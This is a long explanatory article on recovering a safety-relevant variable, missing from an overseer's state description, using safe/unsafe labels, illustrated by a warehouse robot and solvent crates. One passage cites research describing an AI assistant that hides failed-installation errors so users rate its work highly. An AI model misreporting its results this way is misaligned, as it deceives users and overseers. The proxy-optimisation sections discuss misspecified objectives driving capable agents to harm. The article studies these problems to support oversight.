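# Identifying a hidden variable that determines harm from labels on behaviour

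## What does it mean for a safety-relevant variable to be missing, and to be identifiable?

A safety constraint is a rule that forbids an AI system from taking certain actions. The overseer, the person or organisation that writes the rule, has to state it in terms of some description of the situation, and that description may leave out what makes an action harmful. People can often still judge, case by case, whether the system behaved safely. Identifying a hidden safety variable means working out from these judgements what the description left out. The problem belongs partly to statistics, where identifiability is an old topic, and partly to causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to recover the underlying causes of raw data such as images.

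### Solvent in a warehouse

Suppose a robot moves crates around a warehouse. The overseer's software describes each crate by its position and weight. Some crates hold solvent, which the software does not record. A crate set beside a heater starts a fire if it holds solvent and does no harm otherwise. In warehouse 1, 30% of the crates hold solvent, and exactly those crates are red. In warehouse 2, 60% hold solvent, and half of all crates are red regardless of content. Position and weight give no clue to the content in either warehouse.

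Position and weight are the state features, the variables the overseer uses to describe a situation and write constraints. Content is the hidden variable because it affects harm but is not among the features and cannot be computed from them. The raw observation is the full sensor record (camera image and scale reading), from which the software computes the features. In warehouse 1, colour reveals content and is visible in the image, so the raw observation contains the hidden variable although the features do not. In warehouse 2, colour does not reveal content, and neither does anything else in the image.

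The mixing function is the unknown function that turns the underlying variables, such as content, colour, position and lighting, into the raw observation. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) defines it as a smooth map from N underlying variables to at least N observed dimensions, with a smooth inverse on its range. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) makes nearly the same assumption. This is a strong assumption, because an invertible map means that any difference in the underlying variables changes the raw observation. The assumption fails in Warehouse 2, where two crates that differ only in content give the same image.

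A safety officer, the labeller, watches the robot and marks each episode safe or unsafe, or says which of two episodes was better. These judgements are behaviour labels. Each label applies to what the robot did and does not mention solvent.

Each warehouse is an environment, a setting that has its own distribution of data but shares some mechanisms with other settings. Heat acts on solvent in the same way in both warehouses, but the share of solvent crates and the link between content and colour differ. An intervention changes how one or more variables are generated. If the manager of warehouse 1 tossed a coin for each crate and painted it red on heads, colour would no longer depend on content, and the intervention on colour would be perfect. If a new supplier painted nine in ten solvent crates red, along with a few of the others, colour would still depend on content, but less strongly, and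 the intervention would be soft.

The robot may also have learned its own way of sorting crates, for instance by how the load shifts during a lift. Such a variable might group solvent with bottled water and match no word the overseer uses. This is an ontology mismatch, in which two parties describe the world with different variables, so a term one party uses may have no counterpart among the other's.

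### A rule over the features can use only the average harm

Write x for the state features, h for the hidden variable (1 for solvent, 0 for anything else) and a for the action. Harm is a function of all three, harm(x, h, a). In the warehouse it equals 1 when h = 1 and a puts the crate beside the heater, and 0 otherwise. A constraint written over the features has access to x and a only, so it must treat alike any two crates with the same x. What it lets through when it permits a at x is therefore

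E[harm | x, a] = Σₕ P(h | x, a) · harm(x, h, a),

the harm averaged over everything the hidden variable might be. For a robot that picks crates without regard to content, the average for a heater placement is 0.3 in warehouse 1 and 0.6 in warehouse 2. A constraint forbids actions whose harm, or probability of harm, exceeds a limit. With a limit of 5%, the rule closes the space beside the heater to every crate, including the seven in ten in warehouse 1 that could stand there safely. With a limit of 40%, it opens that space to every solvent crate in warehouse 1. No limit lets the rule separate one crate from another.

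| | Warehouse 1 | Warehouse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crates that hold solvent | 30% | 60% |
| Solvent crates that are red | 100% | 50% |
| Other crates that are red | 0% | 50% |
| Average harm of a heater placement | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Lowest error in guessing content from the features | 30% | 40% |
| Lowest error in guessing content from features and colour | 0% | 40% |

The lowest error without any clue comes from always guessing the commoner content.

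Even the average is easy to get wrong, because it depends on who chose the crates. Suppose the overseer estimates it from records of human drivers who can smell the solvent and set solvent crates beside the heater a tenth as often as other crates. In warehouse 1, those records would contain about 3 solvent placements for every 70 harmless ones, or 4%. For a robot that can't smell, the share would be 30%. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) explains that a latent variable can make the statistics of the visible variables shift between offline records and live operation, so a probability of safety estimated from the records can be misleading.

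### Identifiable, and identifiable up to what

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from the usual statistical definition. A model has an unknown parameter θ, and each value of θ implies a distribution of data, P_θ. The parameter is identifiable if the map from θ to P_θ is injective, meaning that different values always imply different distributions. This definition concerns whole distributions, as though the data were unlimited, so collecting more labels of the same kind cannot make an unidentifiable parameter identifiable.

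Two values of θ that imply the same distribution are observationally equivalent, and all the values equivalent to a given one make up its equivalence class. Suppose the records in warehouse 1 contain only position, weight, action and label, and no crate goes beside the heater twice. In one model, 30% of the crates contain solvent and the heater works properly. In another, the crates are all alike, and a faulty heater ignites 30% of those placed beside it. Both models imply the same distribution of records, so collecting more records would not distinguish them.

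The average harm is 0.3 under both models, so an overseer who wants only that average does not need to know which model is correct. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) defines a function of the parameter as identified if it takes the same value on all observationally equivalent parameters. By this definition, the average harm is identified here, but whether a hidden variable exists is not.

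Most positive results also come with a stated ambiguity. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods in causal representation learning usually recover the underlying variables up to a permutation and a separate transformation of each one. A method might isolate the solvent variable perfectly without showing which of its outputs is that variable, or whether 1 or 0 means solvent.

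Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result about people who see everything that matters in two episodes, s and s′, and prefer s with probability σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))). Here G is the total reward of an episode, β is a positive constant and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Because σ is one-to-one, the choice probabilities fix every difference in G, and so fix G up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

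### Three targets

An overseer may only want to know that something is missing, not what it is. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) pursue this goal in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a driving agent was trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, states with and without an ambulance look the same to the agent, so it drives on when it should pull over. They define a blind spot as a state, as the agent represents it, that matches at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action is unacceptable. An agent that knows which states are blind spots can ask for help in them, even if it doesn't learn what an ambulance is.

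Recovering the variable's value in each case is far more demanding. The overseer would then know, for this crate, whether it holds solvent.

An intermediate goal is to recover only the set of harmful actions, which is often enough for writing a constraint. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this is possible. Call two situations equivalent if they give the same distribution of observations. A task, here sorting actions into harmful and harmless, is identifiable if and only if equivalent situations always get the same answer. Suppose a sensor responds identically to acetone and turpentine. Its reading can't distinguish a crate of one from a crate of the other, but both burn, so the same placements are harmful either way. Any crate may stand at the far end of the building, so no sensor is needed to judge that placement.

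Jiao and colleagues quantify the unavoidable error when the condition fails. If two equally likely situations demand different answers but produce identical observations, the best possible error rate is one half. Repeating the observation does not lower it, just as weighing a sealed crate a thousand times gives a very precise weight but does not reveal what is inside. Opening the crate would reveal its contents because it is a different kind of observation.

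### Who can see the variable

How much the labels can contribute depends on who sees the hidden variable. It may be visible in the raw observation, as in warehouse 1. The difficulty is then finding which of the many things in the image matters. Observing something also doesn't tell a robot that it is bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that a robot may observe the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that it should have avoided it.

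One can measure whether a raw observation contains the variable by estimating what share of the uncertainty about the safety label it removes. By this measure, crate colour would score 1 in warehouse 1 and 0 in warehouse 2. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the measure to a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a limit of 72 °C. The share was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared images. These estimates are lower bounds from a simple linear classifier, so the low score for colour images could also mean that the classifier missed something, but the robot's behaviour suggests that it did not. Over 20 trials, a safety filter (software that overrides dangerous actions) with both cameras always lifted the pan in time, while the filter with the colour camera alone failed 85% of the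 time.

In another case, only the labeller sees the variable. The wax experiment is an example when the filter has no infrared camera. The labels came from the infrared images, but the colour-only filter learned from those labels without receiving the images. In the warehouse, the labeller is an officer who reads the shipping papers. The robot's records then contain crates with the same features and placement but opposite labels.

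The AI may be the only one that observes the missing variable. If the robot has a gas sensor whose readings never reach the officer, the labels will reflect what the officer believes about the crates. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages when an installation fails, so a user who sees no error may rate the result highly. Extracting the knowledge inside the system requires translating between the AI's ontology and the human's.

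In other cases, nobody can see the variable when the decision is made, as with the sealed crates in warehouse 2. Labels can still exist because the harm shows afterwards. Kim and colleagues built an example of this with a robot and an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. A camera could detect a spill once grains were on the plate, but before then, a camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that ended in one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened for only one sequence. Whether the variable is hidden therefore depends on the sensors and people in place, and until those change, a constraint can only be based on average harm.

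### What optimisation does to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why the harm from a missing variable can grow as a system gets better at its job. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person cares about, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with each of them. Limited resources make a state feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The robot is given a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those.

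Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering this one slightly would free resources that the robot could use to raise a mentioned one. That would increase the proxy, so the optimisation could not have settled on that state.

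In the warehouse, let one attribute be the distance between solvent and heaters, and let the proxy count deliveries. If every extra metre of distance adds travel time, a robot that optimises deliveries will gradually reduce the distance. This result depends on the resource assumption, so if keeping the distance uses no resources, the theorem does not imply that it will shrink.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. If all floors are at zero, utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. Maximising only revenue plus engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 and lowers the others to zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

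The harm from driving an unmentioned attribute to its minimum depends on how low that minimum is. Their second theorem takes this into account. Roughly, if moving far enough in any direction always makes the world either infeasible or undesirable, then optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, raises two objections. The first is an example in which happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, and utility is x + y. Maximising x alone ends at a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3) but a gain for someone who started at (2, 2). The second is that the theorem's condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can plainly fail under such functions too. Both objections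 seem right, but neither affects the first theorem. Whether omitting an attribute does damage depends on the starting point and on the attribute's minimum, which in the warehouse example is a fire.

It also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, misspecified objective over outcomes causes catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces something of value.

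Identifying the missing attribute removes only part of the danger, because an overseer who learns that solvent matters must still learn how much it matters. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute the person cares about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy can drive the person's utility down to a given level if and only if some efficient state is that bad for them. An efficient state is one where no attribute can rise unless another falls. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

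Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage disappears if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value and the rest of the utility function is specified correctly, because any gain on the proxy is then an equal gain for the person. They concede that it is difficult to require a robot to keep a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

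## Can labels show that a variable is missing?

Conflicting labels on identical features are the basic evidence for a missing variable, but ordinary labelling errors also produce them. For example, a safety officer in warehouse 1 marks one crate beside the heater safe and the next one unsafe, although the software recorded the same position, weight and action for both. A rule that uses only those features would give both crates the same label, so something else made the difference. It may have been a property of the crate, such as its contents, or the officer may have pressed the wrong button or guessed.

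People who work with labels have often assumed that disagreement is error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement in language processing, describes a family of models that assume one true label per item and treat disagreement as noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from inattention or unclear guidelines from disagreement that arises because a task makes people draw on their own beliefs. A missing variable can also cause disagreement. The officers may all be careful and hold the same values, but disagree because the software files two different crates as one item.

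### Two labels on the same placement

Suppose officers mark 30% of heater placements unsafe. One explanation is that 30% of the crates hold solvent and the officers, who read the shipping papers, never make a mistake. Another is that every placement is safe and each officer presses the wrong button 30% of the time. If each placement gets only one label, both explanations predict independent labels with 30% marked "unsafe", so labelling more placements in the same way would not show which explanation is correct.

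A second officer could label each placement without seeing the first label. If solvent explains the labels, the two officers will always agree. If random error explains the labels, the officers will agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Ten matching pairs in a row would then have a probability of about 0.4%. A single mismatch would show that at least one officer had made an error.

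Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version for people choosing between two options. They code the answers Y as +1 and −1 and give each person a stable, unobserved type Z. Write m(Z) for the average answer of people of type Z, and μ for the average over everyone. The variance of m(Z), called τ, measures persistent disagreement. Single anonymous answers fix μ but, unless everyone gives the same answer, leave τ open. Two answers from the same person are independent once Z is given, and both have mean m(Z). Therefore E[Y₁Y₂] = E[m(Z)²], and subtracting μ² gives

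τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ² = Cov(Y₁, Y₂).

In their model, Z belongs to the person, but the algebra is the same if Z is the content of a crate and Y₁ and Y₂ are two officers' labels for it. If safe is coded as +1, μ in the warehouse is 0.4, and τ is 0.84 if solvent explains the labels and 0 if random error does. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that when two models imply the same single-label data, any test based on those data is wrong at least half the time under one of them, so its worst-case error rate is no better than a coin toss's.

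Real cases would usually lie in between. If 20% of crates hold solvent and each officer errs one time in six, the unsafe rate is again 30%, and the officers agree on 72% of crates. An overseer can calculate the 20% and the one in six from those two figures if the officers are right more often than wrong and are equally likely to err on crates with and without solvent. If they are more likely to err on crates with solvent, there are three unknowns and only two figures, so the overseer needs a third labeller.

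Some labels may be guesses. If 30% of the labels are "unsafe", up to 60% of all labels could be coin tosses by officers who couldn't tell but had to choose, with the rest all "safe". Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain reveals this share directly, while repeatedly forcing them to choose does not.

### Errors that labellers share

The calculation so far assumes that officers err independently. Suppose instead that no crate holds solvent, 30% of the crates have dents that the software doesn't record, and both officers wrongly believe that dented crates are a fire risk. The officers agree on every placement, just as they would if they were reading "solvent" in the shipping papers. A pair of labels can therefore show that a hidden variable affects the labels, but not that it affects harm.

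Partly shared errors are harder to notice. Suppose every placement is safe, each officer errs 30% of the time, and one officer copies the other on half of the placements. They then agree 79% of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.58). An overseer who assumed independent, symmetric errors would calculate that about 24% of the placements are dangerous and that each officer errs 12% of the time. Both figures are wrong but look plausible.

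Differences between officers produce another pattern in the labels. If three in ten officers reject every heater placement on principle, each officer is consistent from one placement to the next, but two officers agree about the same placement only 58% of the time.

| What produces the 30% unsafe rate | Agreement of two officers on one placement | Agreement of one officer's labels on two placements |
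|---|---|---|
| Solvent, recognised without error | 100% | 58% |
| Independent random errors | 58% | 58% |
| Three in ten officers reject every heater placement | 58% | 100% |
| A shared false belief about dented crates | 100% | 58% |

Solvent and dents give identical figures, so adding officers with the same beliefs wouldn't distinguish them. The overseer would need labellers with different sources of information, or records of actual fires. The overseer could also wrongly conclude that no variable is missing, because officers who cannot see the contents may agree on every crate without noticing solvent.

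### Predicting where conflicts will occur

Ramakrishnan and colleagues try to predict the blind spots of a simulator-trained agent in unlabelled states. An oracle, which stands in for a human expert and sees the full real state, judges whether the agent's action is acceptable.

This oracle makes no mistakes, so one "unacceptable" label proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can prove that it isn't. If 30% of crates hold solvent, the probability that ten heater placements in a row are all harmless is 2.8%, but if 1% do, it is 90%. The assumption that the oracle is perfect also rules out noise, so conflicting labels must come from a missing variable.

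The labels are noisy when the agent only watches the oracle act. If the oracle moves left where the agent would have moved right, the agent's choice may be a mistake, or both moves may be fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm to combine the labels for each state. It starts from the average label in each state and estimates how often blind spots produce safe labels and how often safe states produce unsafe ones. It then reweights the labels by these rates and repeats until the estimates settle. When the oracle judges the agent's own actions, they set the rate of false alarms (unsafe labels from safe states) to zero.

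A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then extends the result to unvisited states. Blind spots are rare, so the researchers repeat examples of them during training. This repetition inflates the predicted probabilities, so they hold back 30% of the data and choose a threshold at which the predicted share of blind spots matches the share in the training data. The method relies on blind spots correlating with features the agent has. For example, an agent with no concept of an ambulance might still detect a large vehicle.

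The researchers tested the method in two games. In Catcher, a paddle moves under falling fruit. In the real version, some fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points if the paddle is directly under it. In FlappyBird, a bird flies between pipes, and near copper pipes it must stay low or lose 100 points. The agent's features leave out the type of fruit in Catcher and the pipe's material in FlappyBird. A strict oracle accepts only the best action, while a lenient one rejects only actions much worse than the best. The F1 score combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect. The Catcher scores below are for states without feedback.

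| Source of labels | Catcher F1, strict oracle | Catcher F1, lenient oracle | FlappyBird reward, lenient oracle | How often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.46 | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, then a judgement of each difference | 0.45 | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
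| None, agent never asks | – | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | – | 13 | 100% |

The type of feedback mattered because it determined which states received labels. An expert in Catcher keeps away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain few states near it. Corrections let the agent drift towards the fruit before the oracle steps in, so they cover the dangerous states. The most surprising result came when the oracle reviewed each difference after a demonstration. The review correctly cleared the early, harmless differences, but the agent then flew on into states that no demonstration had covered and did worse than an agent that never asked. Even with corrections, the reward stayed far below that of an agent that always asks. These results come from two small games with simulated experts, and the near-perfect score depends on labelling randomly chosen states, which few people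 could do with a real robot.

### Inferring what an agent cannot see

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method that works in the opposite direction. An observer who knows every relevant feature and the best policy watches someone else make mistakes, and tries to work out which features that actor cannot see. The method uses Bayesian inference on the observed actions to estimate a blind-spot vector with a 1 for each invisible feature, a noise rate for random slips, and the value the actor assumes for each feature they cannot see.

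The first test used a 10 × 10 grid with one object, which the agent should collect if green and avoid if red. The agent could not see colour, treated every object as green, and acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the method gave 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent saw both distances but not colour. It also estimated, with about 80% probability, that the agent's actions matched a policy that assumes green. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the agent might assume green eight times in ten, or it might weigh both colours every time.

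The noise estimate was much worse, with 40% as the most likely value instead of 10%. But the method still had to account for noise, because it reported blind spots that did not exist when the agent acted at random 30% of the time and the researchers fixed its noise rate at 1%.

In the second test, people cooked dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of their actions were errors, but only 7% involved the salt and sugar. The method found the exact blind-spot vector about 30% of the time, against 0.2% for a random guess, and inferred that people most often mistook the salt for sugar. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that when errors are frequent, the data can fit either a blind spot with little noise or heavy noise alone, and they recommend strong prior assumptions to choose between them.

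Unlike the labels in the warehouse, this method can identify the missing feature, because the observer already has a list of candidates. An officer could use it to discover that the robot does not register solvent, but only if the officer's own description includes solvent. Otherwise the vector has no entry for it.

### Corrections that fit no known objective

People can also signal a missing feature by pushing a robot. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a robot arm whose objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between a cup and a table. If someone pushes the arm away from their body and the robot has no feature for distance from the person, a standard learning rule attributes the push to whatever known feature happened to change. The robot might then learn to carry the cup closer to the table, which the person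 didn't intend.

Their remedy is to estimate how well any known objective explains the input. For a complete demonstration x with features Φ(x), they model the person as choosing x with probability proportional to

exp(−β θ·Φ(x)),

where θ holds the weights and β measures how closely the person follows them. Doubling θ and halving β gives the same probabilities, so data cannot fix both, and the researchers set the length of θ to 1. If β is low for every θ, no objective the robot can express explains what the person did.

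A single push is too little for this full calculation in real time. The robot instead finds u*, the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in its known features, and compares it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down and wastes little effort, so β̂ is high. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and lowers the cup by accident has wasted most of the effort, as far as the robot's features go, so β̂ is low and the robot hardly updates its weights.

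In a study with 12 participants, β̂ was significantly higher when the correction concerned a known feature than when it concerned an unknown one (p = 0.0017). In another study with 12 people, using β̂ brought the robot's final behaviour closer to the target when the correction concerned an unknown feature (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when the feature was known. Bobu and colleagues describe the method as a first step because it reduces how much the robot learns from inputs that its known features can't account for, but does not identify the missing feature.

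Experiments with demonstrations showed how the signal can fail. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) collected 12 demonstrations in each of four scenarios. When people steered a cup around a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, the robot had high confidence in the right objective for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every objective. The researchers then repeated this instruction with the person in a different position, and some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

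The opposite failure occurred with a feature the robot did have, distance to the table. The robot measured this distance at every point of the path, so the ideal demonstration was to lower the cup at once and keep it low. People lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained, although the 12 demonstrations combined indicated the right feature.

Blind-spot prediction needs correlation between known and missing features to extend to new states, but here that correlation hid the fact that a feature was missing. Bobu and colleagues add that a richer set of objectives makes the problem worse, because more inputs will fit some wrong objective with a little noise. They expect that exposing the misfit will require a larger and more varied set of inputs.

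### Learning a penalty for what the model omits

An overseer might teach the system a penalty without first diagnosing whether a variable is missing. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) describes an agent that learns a penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration. Their longer paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), uses the example of a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way. The robot collects feedback, fits a model that predicts the penalty in other states, and plans again with the penalty included. The task still takes priority, and a slack parameter limits how much expected task reward the robot may give up to protect the rug.

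Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires state features rich enough to predict the side effect. The rug must already be in the robot's description of the state, so the labels supply a missing penalty for a known feature. In their survey of the field, Saisubramanian and colleagues also judge the approach unsuitable for safety-critical harm, because it ranks completing the task above avoiding the side effect.

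The same requirement applies to *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), in which a robot chooses both where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. The robot groups states by their features, asks more questions in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions, and weighs each type of feedback by the effort it takes and how likely the person is to give it. In four simulated domains, this method caused about as much harm as the best alternatives, or less. In one domain, breaking a vase is a mild side effect on carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. The robot's features record both the vase and the carpet. Without the carpet feature, no penalty based on the remaining features could be right for both floors. The paper also assumes that human feedback is accurate, so the method doesn't have to account for noise.

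### Asking for the feature itself

Several robotics papers from 2026 use feedback richer than labels. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person corrects the robot in words, and a language model uses the correction to add a feature, make existing ones more general or remove irrelevant ones. An officer who told the robot to keep solvent away from heat would name in one sentence the variable that thousands of safe and unsafe labels fail to identify. But the officer must know that solvent is the problem, and the robot still needs a way to detect it.

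In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction. This method builds on an earlier one in which a person guides the robot from places where an unknown feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to one side. A neural network learns the new feature from a few such paths. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a narrower problem. Its method finds features that earlier feedback covered too thinly and requests explanations about them.

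These methods add a new kind of observation, as the theorem by Saravanan and colleagues requires, but they don't make single binary labels any more informative than they were in 2018.

### Acting on a location

With only labels, the overseer can detect the region of feature space where a variable is missing. In the warehouse, that region is the floor beside the heater, where labels conflict even though independent officers agree about each case. The overseer cannot tell from the labels that the variable is solvent, because any property shared by the same 30% of crates, such as a supplier or a type of lid, would produce the same pattern. The overseer also cannot rule out other regions, because there are no labels for places where the robot has never put a crate.

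Knowing only the region is still enough for some precautions. The robot can call an officer before it uses the space, as the agents in Catcher and FlappyBird did. The manager can also change the building, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. A person makes small changes to the surroundings so that the agent's usual behaviour does less damage, even if the agent's state features don't include the cause. A fence around the heater would prevent the fires in warehouse 1, but it would also keep out the harmless crates.

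## Why can labels be predicted perfectly while the variable stays unknown?

A robot that uses the camera image as well as the state features can predict every label in warehouse 1, not just find the region where labels conflict, because the solvent crates there are exactly the red ones. A rule forbidding solvent crates beside the heater and a rule forbidding red crates there would both predict the labels perfectly. The officer's labels don't record either property, and no crate in the building has one without the other, so even a million more labels from warehouse 1 could not distinguish the two rules.

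Suppose the robot learns the colour rule, which would score perfectly on fresh crates from warehouse 1, and then moves to warehouse 2. There it keeps out the 20% of crates that are red and harmless, and admits the 30% that hold solvent and are not red. The colour rule is wrong about half of the crates, whereas banning every crate would be wrong about 40%. Of the crates that the colour rule allows beside the heater, 60% catch fire.

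### Recovering the variables from images

Warehouse 1 is an extreme case because colour and content are perfectly linked, but the difficulty remains when the underlying variables are independent and the image reveals all of them. An overseer might hope to recover every variable from unlabelled images first, then use the labels only to pick out the one that matters. Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for the first step, assumes that the underlying variables are statistically independent and tries to unmix the observations into independent parts. If the mixing function is linear and the variables are not Gaussian (do not follow a bell curve), ICA recovers the variables but not their order or scale.

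For nonlinear mixing it fails. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the mixing function. The basic construction, which *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces to work by Darmois in 1952, needs only two observed quantities. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two pixels, and define

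g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The rank of the second pixel's brightness, x₂, among all images in which the first pixel has the same brightness, x₁, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and the rank determine x₂, so no information is lost. A method that relies only on independence would therefore have to accept the brightness of the first pixel as one of the true underlying variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, because the same argument works for any observed quantity.

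*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for methods that try to give each underlying variable its own output. For any two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. Both sets of variables can generate the same images, so a method that separates one set perfectly must mix the variables in the other.

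Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image collections. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true values of the variables. They add that their theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data. Real images may have structure that a method could exploit, but researchers have to assume that structure, and they cannot confirm the assumption from unlabelled images.

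### A label that fixes only a sum

Gaussian variables give the simplest example. Let V be the vapour a crate gives off and H the heat at the spot where the robot puts it, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. If V and H are independent standard Gaussian variables, their joint density is

p(v, h) = (1/2π) · exp(−(v² + h²)/2).

The density depends only on the distance of the point (v, h) from the origin, and rotation leaves that distance alone. For any angle θ, the variables

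V′ = V cos θ − H sin θ and H′ = V sin θ + H cos θ

are therefore independent standard Gaussians too. A mixing function that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images from V′ and H′ as the original one does from V and H.

Now suppose the officer gives each placement a danger score, Y = V + H. At 45°, H′ equals (V + H)/√2, so the score is √2 · H′. In this version, H′ alone causes the danger. At other angles, the score depends on V′ and H′ in other proportions, but every version predicts it perfectly. The score gives only the sum of V and H, so a score of 2 could mean strong vapour at average heat, or average vapour at strong heat. Knowing the score alone reduces the standard deviation of V only from 1 to about 0.71.

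An overseer who knew that both variables count equally could rule out every rotation and reflection except those that give the original pair or the same pair with its names swapped. With three equally weighted variables, this knowledge is not enough, because rotating them by any angle around the direction of their sum changes neither the total nor the joint distribution.

Extra assumptions can help. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) rules out the rotations by assuming that the underlying variables influence the observed ones in a sparse pattern. In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) point out that ordinary training on labels does not guarantee recovery of the variables behind them, but that having as many kinds of label as variables can be enough when the variables are independent and not Gaussian.

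### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

The ambiguity remains even if the overseer can list the relevant variables and knows exactly how they determine the label. In neuro-symbolic prediction, for example, a neural network turns an image into named concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a logical rule written by people turns those concepts into a label. Training normally uses only the labels, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which the network fits the labels as well as possible using concepts that do not have their intended meanings.

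The main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network might classify every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The car would still stop at the right times, because "A or B" is true whenever "B or A" is. The network might also classify both as red lights. Adding training images doesn't help, even if they cover every combination of lights and pedestrians.

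One can count the shortcuts. Write g for the true concepts in a scene, α(g) for the concepts the network reports and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network gets every label right if β(α(g)) = β(g) for all g in the training data. If the image reveals the true concepts and each set of concepts implies one label, the number of shortcuts is

(number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1,

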